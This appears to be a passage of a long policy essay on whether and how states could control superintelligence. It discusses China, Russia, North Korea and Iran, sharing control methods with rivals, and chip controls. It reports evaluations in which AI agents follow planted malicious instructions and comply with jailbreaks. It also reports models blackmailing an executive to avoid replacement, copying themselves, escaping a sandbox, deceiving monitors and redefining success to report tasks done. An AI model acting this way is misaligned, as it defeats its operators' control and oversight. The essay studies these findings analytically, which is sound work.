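ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, offers the less dramatic explanation that Chinese safety research is limited more by a lack of money than by a lack of belief in AI risk. A graduate in China who wants to work on AI risk full time can choose between an underfunded PhD and a handful of jobs. Worrying about AI is "more of a hobby" there, while in San Francisco or London it can be a well-paid career.

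Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Chinese law places charities under the Communist Party's leadership and encourages donors to support approved causes, such as schools and hospitals. A 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register or work through an approved partner, and the security authorities supervise them. Over the following years, many Chinese non-profits that had raised 80–90% of their money abroad came to raise that share at home. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety, and almost none of this could legally reach an independent Chinese group.

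State-backed institutions that also have other roles therefore do most of the work. Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about one in ten of the Chinese papers in Concordia AI's database of frontier safety research, but it also builds models. Its head, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards.

This explains very well why China has so few independent safety groups. It is less convincing for the state, which has plenty of money and has chosen to spend it on other things. If Chinese leaders thought a superintelligence might overthrow them within five years, they could quickly fund a large safety institute. That they haven't suggests the shortage of safety work is partly due to their not believing this.

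### Tests of Chinese models

Official statements about controlling AI matter less if the country's own models are poorly controlled. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published tests of three DeepSeek models alongside American ones. In one test, AI agents did ordinary tasks while reading material that contained planted malicious instructions. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. In a simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common trick for getting past refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

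CAISI is part of the US government, which wants customers to buy American AI, and the commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But the gap it found is very large, and anybody can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the tests. The Chinese think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority also tested models that write code, and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. When CAISI tested a successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026, it focused on the model's abilities and found it about eight months behind the leading American systems.

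The results for Moonshot's Kimi models are similar. In an independent evaluation published in 2026, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues compared Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi had similar abilities in areas that could help someone build a weapon, but refused far fewer dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The evaluators also found that Kimi had a worrying ability to carry out sabotage and a worrying tendency to copy itself, but they saw no sign of long-term malicious goals. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Mint reports that researchers later got Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons, and that Moonshot began a review.

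Most of these tests measure whether a model helps people it should refuse. Such help can seriously harm victims, but a state whose model helps anyone with anything could still be able to switch it off. The planted-instruction test is more relevant to control, because the owner of a hijacked agent has lost control of it to someone else.

Tests of whether models resist their own operators show a much smaller national difference. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models in a fictional company, where each was given information that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek's R1 in 79%. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and all these models are now old. But Anthropic's model tried blackmail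 more often than DeepSeek's, so it is hard to argue that the company rigged the test in its own favor.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China gave two open-weight models, one from the Chinese company Alibaba and one from the American company Meta, the tools to operate a computer and told them to make working copies of themselves. Alibaba's model succeeded in 90% of trials and Meta's in 50%. The researchers had asked for the copies, so the trials measured only ability, but that ability would make a later escape harder to reverse.

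American developers have clearly done better at stopping misuse. Neither side has a convincing lead in making systems that stay under their operators' control, and the worst known escape so far involved an American system. Concordia AI, which tests models regularly, reported in *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August several models had crossed a key risk threshold.

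Chinese companies have responded to some of this. DeepSeek says it tests for safety throughout development, and it advises customers to restrict agents' permissions and require human approval for important operations. By October, Concordia AI was reporting that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for hacking and that ByteDance had a new safety department.

Chinese models with weak safeguards are also used outside China. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to the introduction to Trivium's podcast. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.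 The chairs called the use of these models a security risk, warned that removing them later would take years, and wanted to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The companies had chosen the models largely because they were cheap and easy to adapt.

### Does Western safety practice transfer to China?

Before writing about *Qiushi*, jacquesthibs claimed in the title of a post that the Western AI safety playbook "doesn't transfer to China". If this is true in general, Sarvia is less likely to copy Dunmore's caution. The claim seems true of Western institutions but mostly false of the ideas and techniques.

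Much Western safety work depends on rich donors, independent non-profits, and employees who resign and talk to the press. China's laws on charities and foreign groups make the first two hard to rely on. An engineer who wanted to warn the Chinese public about a dangerous model would also need a publisher willing to risk displeasing the Communist Party, so campaigns that use bad publicity to pressure companies would be harder to run there.

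Western ideas about AI safety do reach readers in China. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines how mainland Chinese media covered four Western essays, including Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Of 61 Chinese sources, 85% presented the essays neutrally, and coverage of Amodei's essay probably reached more than a million readers. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although all four essays discuss it at length. A prominent financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat.

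This neutral coverage suggests that Chinese engineers have heard the argument and don't regard it as purely foreign, though it doesn't prove that readers agree, and the outlets were mostly technology and finance publications. Official hostility can also be narrower than it sounds. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" on September 14, then said the next day that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI getting out of control.

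Techniques should transfer best, because a method for monitoring a model works the same way whoever owns the computer. Chinese researchers already work on many of the same problems, including agents that copy themselves and hostile retraining that removes refusals. Ma Xingjun of Fudan University studies how AI might improve itself safely. Ma told the reporter 张 (2026), in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* ("When AI starts upgrading itself, how do people keep hold of the steering wheel?"), that systems sometimes report a task as finished when they have actually changed the measure of success. OpenAI's staff would recognise this problem. Ma considers talk of AI doom exaggerated but thinks safety has to advance along with ability, a view close to that of many American researchers.

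Some Western practices could also fit into Chinese institutions if redesigned. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) starts from China's existing disaster system, which has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. Western developers have written safety policies under which they test a model for dangerous abilities and prepare stronger protections before the model develops those abilities. The paper suggests using such policies for prevention and warning. A Chinese official could then adopt a method that Anthropic also uses and treat it as ordinary emergency planning.

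China's own institutions can provide some control over the AI systems it builds, even without Western ones. They would have the most trouble controlling a project that the party's leaders badly wanted. A worried engineer at a secret Chinese military laboratory could go only to superiors, who might have promised the leadership quick results, while an engineer at Dunmore, in a free country, could go to a court, a newspaper or a rival company.

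### Russia, North Korea and Iran

The other states on the American list are much further from training a superintelligence, and far less is known about how they would control one.

Russia has the best chance of the three. It has strong mathematicians and two large developers, Sber and Yandex, but sanctions limit its supply of advanced chips, and many of its programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and at the start of 2025 he told the government and Sberbank to work with China on it. Some Russian developers already build on Chinese models. T-Bank's T-pro 2.0, for example, is adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. For now, Russia can build modest systems and adapt better Chinese ones, which start with whatever safeguards the Chinese developer built in.

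Russian writers have discussed the problem of controlling advanced AI. A voluntary ethics code that Russian companies began signing in 2021 has a section on AI that improves itself, and calls for state control over the use of "strong" AI. In September 2026 the state news agency TASS interviewed Alexander Stepanov, a military expert at a Russian state academy, who said the question was shifting from what AI can do to whether people can be sure of stopping it. He used this mainly to accuse Washington of accepting existential risks as long as America kept control of military AI. One expert's opinion doesn't show whether Russia's own army would accept a shutdown procedure that slowed it down.

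North Korea would struggle to train a leading AI model even with enough money for the chips. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. At a hypothetical $30,000 each, that would buy 50,000 advanced chips, but North Korea would have to find someone willing to break sanctions to sell them. It would then need roughly 70 megawatts to run them, and the country is chronically short of electricity. Training the model would also take engineers with experience that few North Koreans could have acquired.

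North Korea could more plausibly rent or steal a superintelligence than build one. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to get remote jobs at large American technology companies and then to do the work, often without the skills to do it themselves. A government with workers already inside those companies might not need to break in from outside. But workers who depend on Claude to write ordinary code would be poorly placed to build monitors to keep a stolen superintelligence under the government's control.

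Iran is in a similar position, though it has better universities and has had less success at theft. In March 2025 its government presented a prototype of a national AI platform, which it said would keep working if the country lost its internet connection. This shows that Iran wants to be independent of foreign suppliers. There is very little public evidence about what it would do if such a system stopped following orders.

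Neither North Korea nor Iran seems likely to train a superintelligence before many other countries do. They could run one much sooner if China published its weights. Beijing introduced new export controls on AI in October 2026, but Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight releases. According to Schaefer's discussion with Trivium, only a major security incident might change Beijing's mind about such releases, and by then North Korea could already have downloaded the model.

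## Whether to give a rival the methods of control

Suppose Dunmore has learned how to keep a superintelligence under control, which no real developer has done yet. Sarvia is training its own system but doesn't know how to control it. If that system escaped, it could do as much harm in Dunmore's country as in Sarvia, so Dunmore has a selfish reason to explain its methods to a government it regards as an enemy. The United States had a similar reason in the early 1960s, when it told the Soviet Union how to lock nuclear weapons.

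### The lock on the bomb

At that time, some allied pilots in West Germany and Turkey sat in aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, ready to take off. American inspectors found that the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield planned to shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, but Harold Agnew, a physicist on the inspection, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

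A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from arming unless somebody enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe. The early ones were combination locks or switches that took a four-digit code. Later models take up to 12 digits, and too many wrong guesses disable the weapon. Designers also buried the lock deep in the warhead, so that anyone who tried to bypass it would ruin the bomb.

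A lock like this gives control to whoever holds the code. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil but couldn't use it, because Russia controlled the codes. Washington had no such power over Soviet bombs, because it had shared only the idea of the lock and Moscow chose its own codes. The locks made Americans safer from a rogue Soviet officer but not from the Soviet leadership.

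In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia. The Soviet case was the easiest because a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks on nuclear weapons in a public speech in December 1962, which Moscow could read. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but it could use the idea of locks without entering into any agreement.

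By the 1990s the locks were much more complicated. China asked for help with them, but the Clinton administration refused because explaining them would have revealed too much about American warheads. The two countries' weapons laboratories discussed less sensitive subjects from 1994 until 1999, when the exchanges ended amid accusations that China had stolen warhead designs.

Pakistan didn't get the American locks for nuclear weapons either. Officials in Washington concluded that the law forbade sharing them, and Pakistan feared they would contain a hidden kill switch. From 2001 the United States spent about $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision equipment and training, and Pakistan developed its own lock.

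The United States cooperated much more closely with Russia. For about a decade after 1994, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material. Scientists from the two countries had begun getting to know each other before the Soviet Union fell, partly through a joint experiment in 1988 to measure nuclear tests.

Ding finds that even when the leading state wants to help, the complexity of the technology affects whether it can. A simple method, such as putting a coded switch in the arming circuit, can be described in a speech, and a competent engineer can work out the rest. A complex method depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and can't fully write down. To share it, the helper's experts have to look at the other side's designs and answer detailed questions about their own. This reveals things each side wants to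 hide, so the scientists have to trust each other, and that trust takes years to build.

American scientists found a partial way round this with France in the early 1970s. The French described their plans for a lock, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This "negative guidance" reveals less than a blueprint would, but ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one design from about a thousand.

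Whoever receives a safety device also has to use it properly. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, said the US Air Force was so worried about delays that it set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, which doesn't quite contradict him. OpenAI left its monitors off before the Hugging Face attack. Sarvia could likewise accept everything Dunmore offered and then fail to use it properly.

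### What each kind of safety work gives away

A better way of controlling an AI system may also make the system more capable, whereas a better lock on a nuclear bomb doesn't make the bomb more powerful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models safer. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A rival who learned the method would therefore get a product that was better as well as safer.

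*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists this as one of four dangers. Joint safety work might make the world's most advanced AI more capable, or help a rival catch up. It might expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid. It might give a rival the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

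Bucknall and colleagues judge that shared procedures and verification research are easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure and evaluations, though they wouldn't rule out the harder ones. They don't rank every kind of work, but their analysis suggests roughly this order, from the least revealing to the most:

| Safety work | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|
| Shared procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Almost nothing, because they write down what both sides already know |
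| Checks on a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used | Little about the model, but inspectors may see a data centre's hardware and security |
| Tests of the software that monitors AI systems | Little that would make a model stronger |
| Shared computers and research software | Ways to speed up AI research in general |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | How to get the best performance from a model, and sometimes military secrets |
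| Training methods such as RLHF | How to build a more capable model |

Tests rank near the bottom because an evaluator has to find out the most a model can do. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. A weapons programme could also measure its progress with a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

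Unfortunately, the safest things to share are often the least useful to Sarvia. An agreed definition of an incident, for example, won't align a superintelligence. The methods that shape a system's aims probably belong in the last row. They may also depend on tacit knowledge about training, which would make them more like the locks China wanted than the ones McNaughton described.

Some safety lessons are simple but could prevent a disaster. Keeping monitors running during tests would have helped OpenAI a great deal, and not letting one agent authorise another might have helped too. Dunmore could publish both lessons without revealing how it trains its models.

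Sharing these methods could also build on existing working relationships. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and that in 2017 China became American researchers' largest foreign partner on AI safety. These contacts resemble those that helped the Russian and American laboratories, but university researchers may know little about the developers' latest training methods.

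### Whether published methods spread by themselves

Amodei describes a way to spread safety methods without negotiation. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and competition pushes the others to match its practices. When a recruit says they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

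There is some evidence for this. In September 2023, Anthropic published its safety policy, which it calls the first of its kind. Anthropic says more than 16 companies had committed to safety plans by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In China, a state think tank published safety commitments that 17 companies signed.

But the international commitments came out of a government summit in Seoul, so competition for recruits can't be the whole explanation. A company can also sign a plan without adopting good methods. Amodei himself said at the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies had often followed Anthropic's lead, but "not always."

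The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. The safety gains would not justify the race to superintelligence if even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate", as thezvi believes. Recruits may also praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what attracts people.

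Competition for recruits would have little influence on a hostile state. A Sarvian military laboratory doesn't lose engineers to Anthropic, and it has no customers to impress. But published papers would reach it. RLHF came from Western laboratories, and by 2023 researchers at Peking University had published *Safe RLHF*, a version that scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

Whether a method spreads probably depends on who benefits from it. RLHF gives a company a better product. Refusing to help with a biological weapon mostly protects strangers, and the tests of Chinese models found much weaker refusals than in American ones. Methods that keep a system obedient protect its owner, so Sarvia's engineers would study them closely without being encouraged to. Amodei's claim is therefore most convincing for these obedience methods, which Sarvia's neighbours might least want it to have.

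### Obedience to any master

Sarvia's neighbours fear that the methods that keep its AI system from escaping would also make the system a reliable weapon for its generals. Nuclear locks raised the same problem. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as measures that allow authorised use of nuclear weapons and prevent or delay unauthorised use, but the definition does not address whether the authorised use is wise.

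The locks were meant to prevent a nuclear explosion, but American commanders had resisted them because a faulty one might disable a warhead in a war. They changed their minds partly because the locks let them spread nuclear weapons across more of Europe without losing control of them, which made the arsenal easier to use.

AI could follow the same pattern. A general who thinks a drone swarm might turn on its own side will keep it in storage. The Chinese spies who used Claude in 2025 had to check its results because they were unreliable. Problems like these limit what a hostile government can do with AI, and Dunmore would help remove them. The purely corrigible system that Harms proposes, with no moral values of its own, would be especially convenient for a dictator.

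In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it gives people power and lowers the barriers to making dangerous technologies. On this view, a system could cause a catastrophe without escaping human control. Nielsen also thinks that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

This is a serious objection, but it doesn't make the two dangers equal. Sarvia's rulers have cities, bank accounts and families, so other governments can threaten or bargain with them. An escaped superintelligence might have nothing anyone could threaten, and it could harm Sarvia's own people as well as its enemies. Someone who expects an escape to kill everybody could reasonably prefer an obedient Sarvian weapon, much as someone in 1962 could prefer a Soviet arsenal with locks to one without.

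Dunmore could also share methods that are less useful in war. Monitors and off switches, which help people stop a misbehaving system, would help an army less than techniques that make the system carry out long, complicated orders faithfully. Even so, a good off switch would make generals more willing to turn the system on. Teaching Sarvia to build a system that refuses to commit atrocities would be better still, but Sarvia would have little reason to want one.

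### Whether solving alignment would be enough

A world full of obedient systems might not last long. Herd, who works on alignment, made this argument in August 2024 in an essay called *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. In plain words, the argument runs:

1. Developers learn how to make AGI do what it is told.
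2. The first AGIs obey particular people rather than serving humanity as a whole.
3. Nobody uses an early AGI to prevent all the others, a step that writers on AI call a "pivotal act".
4. AGIs that can improve themselves therefore spread to more and more owners.
5. The owner who attacks first probably wins.

So sooner or later somebody attacks, and billions of people may die even though every machine obeyed its owner.

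Herd finds the first premise likely enough to consider what would follow from it. He supports the second by arguing that the people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. A system that follows instructions is probably also easier to build than one with good values, and its owners can correct it when they notice a mistake. One reader replied that an AGI that truly followed instructions would also obey the order "Do the right thing." That is a fair point, but the people in control would still have to want to give that order. Another reader pointed out that the owner of an open model with good values can easily turn it into one that only follows instructions.

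The third premise depends on AI improving gradually. An early AGI couldn't disable every rival's chips overnight, so it would have to sabotage their projects by hacking and then watch for new ones. That might fail or start a nuclear war, and the AGI's owners might not dare to try it.

The fifth premise depends on attack being much easier than defence. Herd imagines an owner who tells an AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, perhaps underground or far from Earth, and design weapons until it has one that will work. He compares the result to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each has a reason to betray the others first.

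An attack becomes much more likely as the number of owners grows. Suppose each owner has a 1% chance of attacking in any year, whatever the others do. With five owners, the chance of getting through 20 years without an attack is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. With 50 owners, it is less than one in 20,000.

One reader objected that the third and fifth premises seem to conflict. If the first attacker wins, the attack has stopped everyone else, so a pivotal act can't be all that difficult. Someone replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult and very bloody, so cautious owners might keep putting it off, and the worst owner might be the one who finally goes ahead. This resolves the conflict but makes the fifth premise less certain, since an owner who expects a bloody and doubtful victory has less reason to strike.

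Another reader thought only biotechnology favoured the attacker so strongly. Someone else pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice, so the AGIs ought to tell their owners if a first strike would probably end in disaster and a cooperative plan was available.

Deterrence also complicates the simple calculation, because owners don't decide independently. More owners means more potential attackers, but also a larger alliance against anyone who attacks. Herd accepts that the world has so far survived a similar standoff with nuclear weapons, though with only nine nuclear powers. Another objection is that this war may never happen, because people will gradually hand decisions to AI systems until the systems' decisions are the ones that matter.

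After the discussion, Herd concluded that people could survive with a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments, but would need a new way to coordinate to survive indefinitely. He hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI will see the danger, declare a global moratorium and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept it.

For Dunmore, the argument depends on whether its help would create another owner. If Sarvia will run its system anyway, help turns a system nobody controls into one Sarvia controls. If only fear of losing control is holding Sarvia back, help removes that fear and adds a player to Herd's game.

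### A request for help

Suppose Sarvia's chief scientist asks for Dunmore's control methods. Sarvia has trained a superintelligence that keeps evading its monitors, and the president wants it running within four days.

The story might be a bluff, since Sarvia could fake an emergency to get years of research without giving anything in return. Dunmore can ask for records of the failed tests. An honest scientist might hesitate to send them because they would reveal a lot about Sarvia's system, but willingness to send them would be good evidence that the danger was real.

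Suppose the records are convincing. Dunmore's engineers estimate a 30% chance that the system escapes if Sarvia runs it without help, and a 5% chance with help. They also estimate a 15% chance that Sarvia will use the system for a catastrophic attack if it stays obedient. Without help, the total risk is 30% plus 15% of the remaining 70%, or about 40%. With help, it is 5% plus 15% of the remaining 95%, or about 19%. Help makes an attack by Sarvia more likely, because the system is more likely to obey, but it roughly halves the total risk.

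That assumes the president will go ahead on Friday whatever Dunmore does. If he would cancel the launch without Dunmore's help, helping would raise the risk from zero to 19%. With these numbers, helping reduces the risk only if Sarvia is at least 48% likely to go ahead alone. The figures are invented, and the comparison treats an escape and an attack as equally bad. The case for helping is stronger if an escape would be worse.

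Rescuing Sarvia also has a longer-term drawback. If Dunmore does it, other governments may learn that they can get Dunmore's methods by behaving recklessly.

Dunmore should probably begin by trying to change the president's mind. It could send him accounts of its worst failures, including how its systems deceived their monitors and how long the engineers took to notice. Such accounts give him a reason to wait, and they usually reveal less than the fixes, which would encourage him to start. Chinese officials appear to have learned about loss of control partly from American accidents, and Sarvia's officials could learn from Dunmore's.

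Dunmore could also publish simple advice: keep the system off every network, leave the monitors on, and make sure people can cut the power without the system's permission. If Sarvia wanted more, its engineers could describe their safety plan and Dunmore could say where it would fail, as the Americans did for the French. Dunmore should withhold the methods that would make the system more capable or more useful to an army, at least until Sarvia had agreed to a long delay and let somebody check that it was keeping its word.

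Even this modest help might not arrive in time. Sarvia could suspect a trick, as Pakistan did, and refuse any software it couldn't inspect. Dunmore might need its own government's permission, which may not come within four days if that government bars foreigners from its best models, as Washington did in June 2026. If the two sides' scientists had never met, little beyond the publishable advice would probably reach Sarvia by Friday.

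## Whether the leading state could impose control on others

Suppose Sarvia's president ignores the advice and plans to launch on Friday. Dunmore's government might consider stopping him by force. Several countries could already destroy a data centre with missiles, but Sarvia has nuclear weapons, so Dunmore would want to be sure that Sarvia couldn't retaliate.

A state with a decisive strategic advantage could be sure of imposing control on others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines such an advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Ordinary military superiority is much less than this. The United States was far stronger than the Taliban in 2001, yet the Taliban govern Afghanistan today. The definition comes from another researcher, Coates, who thinks a state would probably not gain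 such an advantage even if it had the only powerful AI.

### From faster research to power over a rival

People who expect AI to provide a decisive advantage usually reason like this:

1. AI systems take over AI research, so progress becomes much faster.
2. The leading state's lead therefore grows.
3. Its AI systems design new weapons, and the state builds them.
4. Its rivals can neither stop this in time nor retaliate afterwards.

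To show how fast research might become, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. The copies would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments, so progress would speed up by much less than their number and speed alone would allow. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI development into one.

Faster research doesn't automatically lengthen Dunmore's lead, because Sarvia could follow the same path eight months behind. But those months could matter much more than they do now. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. Dunmore's government would then have eight months to act decisively before Sarvia had the same abilities, or less if Sarvia stole the weights.

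Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could defeat its rivals in most ways without being able to disarm their nuclear forces. For example, it might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's power grid and water supply. With a "strategic monopoly", a state could also find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down whatever the enemy fired.

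Subnuclear dominance might be enough to wreck Sarvia's training run. But Sarvia could start again, so the government would have to repeat the attack for as long as Sarvia had chips and engineers, and each attack might start a war.

Weapons also take time to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. The paper raises the concern that a defender could not replace its weapons quickly enough after AI found a way to defeat them. But an attacker has to build things too. Suppose a network of undersea sensors would normally take five years to design and four to build and install. An AI that did the design in a month would cut the total from nine years to just over four, still far longer than an eight-month lead. Robots might shorten the construction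 time. A cyberattack needs no factory, so it is probably the quickest route to a decisive weapon, but nobody could fully test an attack on Sarvia's nuclear command network before relying on it.

A disarming strike on a nuclear state would have to be almost perfect. China has at least 600 nuclear warheads, so a strike that destroyed 99% of them would leave at least six. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear states could thwart such attacks with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They are less confident, and suggest that people who speculate about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

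An imperfect weapon could still make an attack more tempting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be to justify a nuclear first strike. Leaving out a fixed cost, it is *V = D(1 − p)/p*, where *D* is the damage from a nuclear war and *p* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If *p* is 10%, the prize must be worth nine times the damage, but if AI raises *p* to 90%, one ninth of the damage is enough. The paper argues that a race for powerful AI lacks even this restraint, because the loser could not retaliate. That assumes the winner's dominance would be absolute, which Fearon disputes.

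Slow construction also gives rivals time to react. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that if an advantage grows gradually, other states can build their own systems or attack the project before it is finished. A decisive advantage therefore seems to require a sudden leap, which slow construction makes less likely.

Superior power is therefore least likely to work against China and Russia, which have large nuclear forces and are the most likely of the listed states to build a superintelligence. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and the United States was able to bomb its nuclear sites in June 2025 without a superintelligence. North Korea has far fewer warheads than China, but its artillery can reach Seoul, so it could kill many South Koreans even if an attack destroyed its nuclear weapons.

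### A coalition that offers terms

Dario Amodei proposed a less violent use of superior power in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and slow its adversaries' access to chips. It would use its lead to gain "robust military superiority", a phrase Katzke and Futerman quote, and offer to share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same offer.

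The lead might need to last only a short time. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Amodei's view that AI can help build smarter AI, so a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991".

That phrase shows why the offer might fail. Many people in the West see 1991 as the year the Cold War ended well, but the Chinese Communist Party sees it as the year the Soviet Communist Party fell and its country broke up. Xi Jinping has repeatedly told officials to learn from that collapse. An offer of cheap medicines and fast growth might appeal to Chinese citizens, but their rulers could see it as a demand for surrender. If they were only months behind, they would also have good reason to refuse and keep building their own AI.

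The coalition's members would also have to trust its leader. The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic shut out people from allied countries and China alike. Governments that expected a share of the benefits would probably want a firmer guarantee than an American promise.

### What chip controls can deny

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to enriched uranium, which is also physical, hard to make and possible to count, unlike an idea for a better training method. They also report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its results on standard tests.

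The chip controls cause difficulties. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. A chip shortage also limits how many copies of a finished model a country can run, whether for research or for war.

But the gap in ability is much smaller than the controls' supporters might have hoped. In May 2026, more than three and a half years after the controls began, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was only about eight months behind the leading American systems. The eight months don't measure the effect of the controls, because nobody can observe how well Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. They might have matched the American developers or even overtaken them.

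A country with far fewer chips than its rival can still have AI that is only slightly less capable. Suppose each country's stock of chips doubles every year and Sarvia has an eighth as many as Dunmore's country, which puts Sarvia three years behind in hardware. It can make up much of that lag by using its chips more efficiently, training its AI on the answers of Dunmore's model, and giving most of its chips to a single project.

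Smugglers also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. To make smuggling harder, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that chips check their own location by timing signals from known landmarks. This would locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, and a chip in the wrong country could switch itself off.

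Washington has also relaxed its own rules by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite this as evidence that the United States has not consistently tried to win a race. Nvidia argues that a ban would push Chinese companies to build everything on Chinese chips.

How long the controls can work depends largely on when China can make enough good chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. China would then still have to mass-produce the chips. In the longer run, Rendall and colleagues expect better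 algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

Export controls on advanced AI chips can probably delay China by months or a few years, but they can't keep superintelligence from it permanently. The delay is useful only if the leading state uses it, for example to work on alignment. The controls could last longer against North Korea and Iran, which can't make such chips, but only until China has plenty to sell.

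### Mutual sabotage

Rivals could also use the delay to sabotage the leading state's project. Hendrycks and colleagues think no great power would sit by while another approached a monopoly on superintelligence, because success would leave the other powers at the owner's mercy and a loss of control would endanger everyone. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

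They expect rivals to begin with mild attacks and go further if those fail:

- **Spying.** Agents break into the developers' phones or office messages to learn what they are building.
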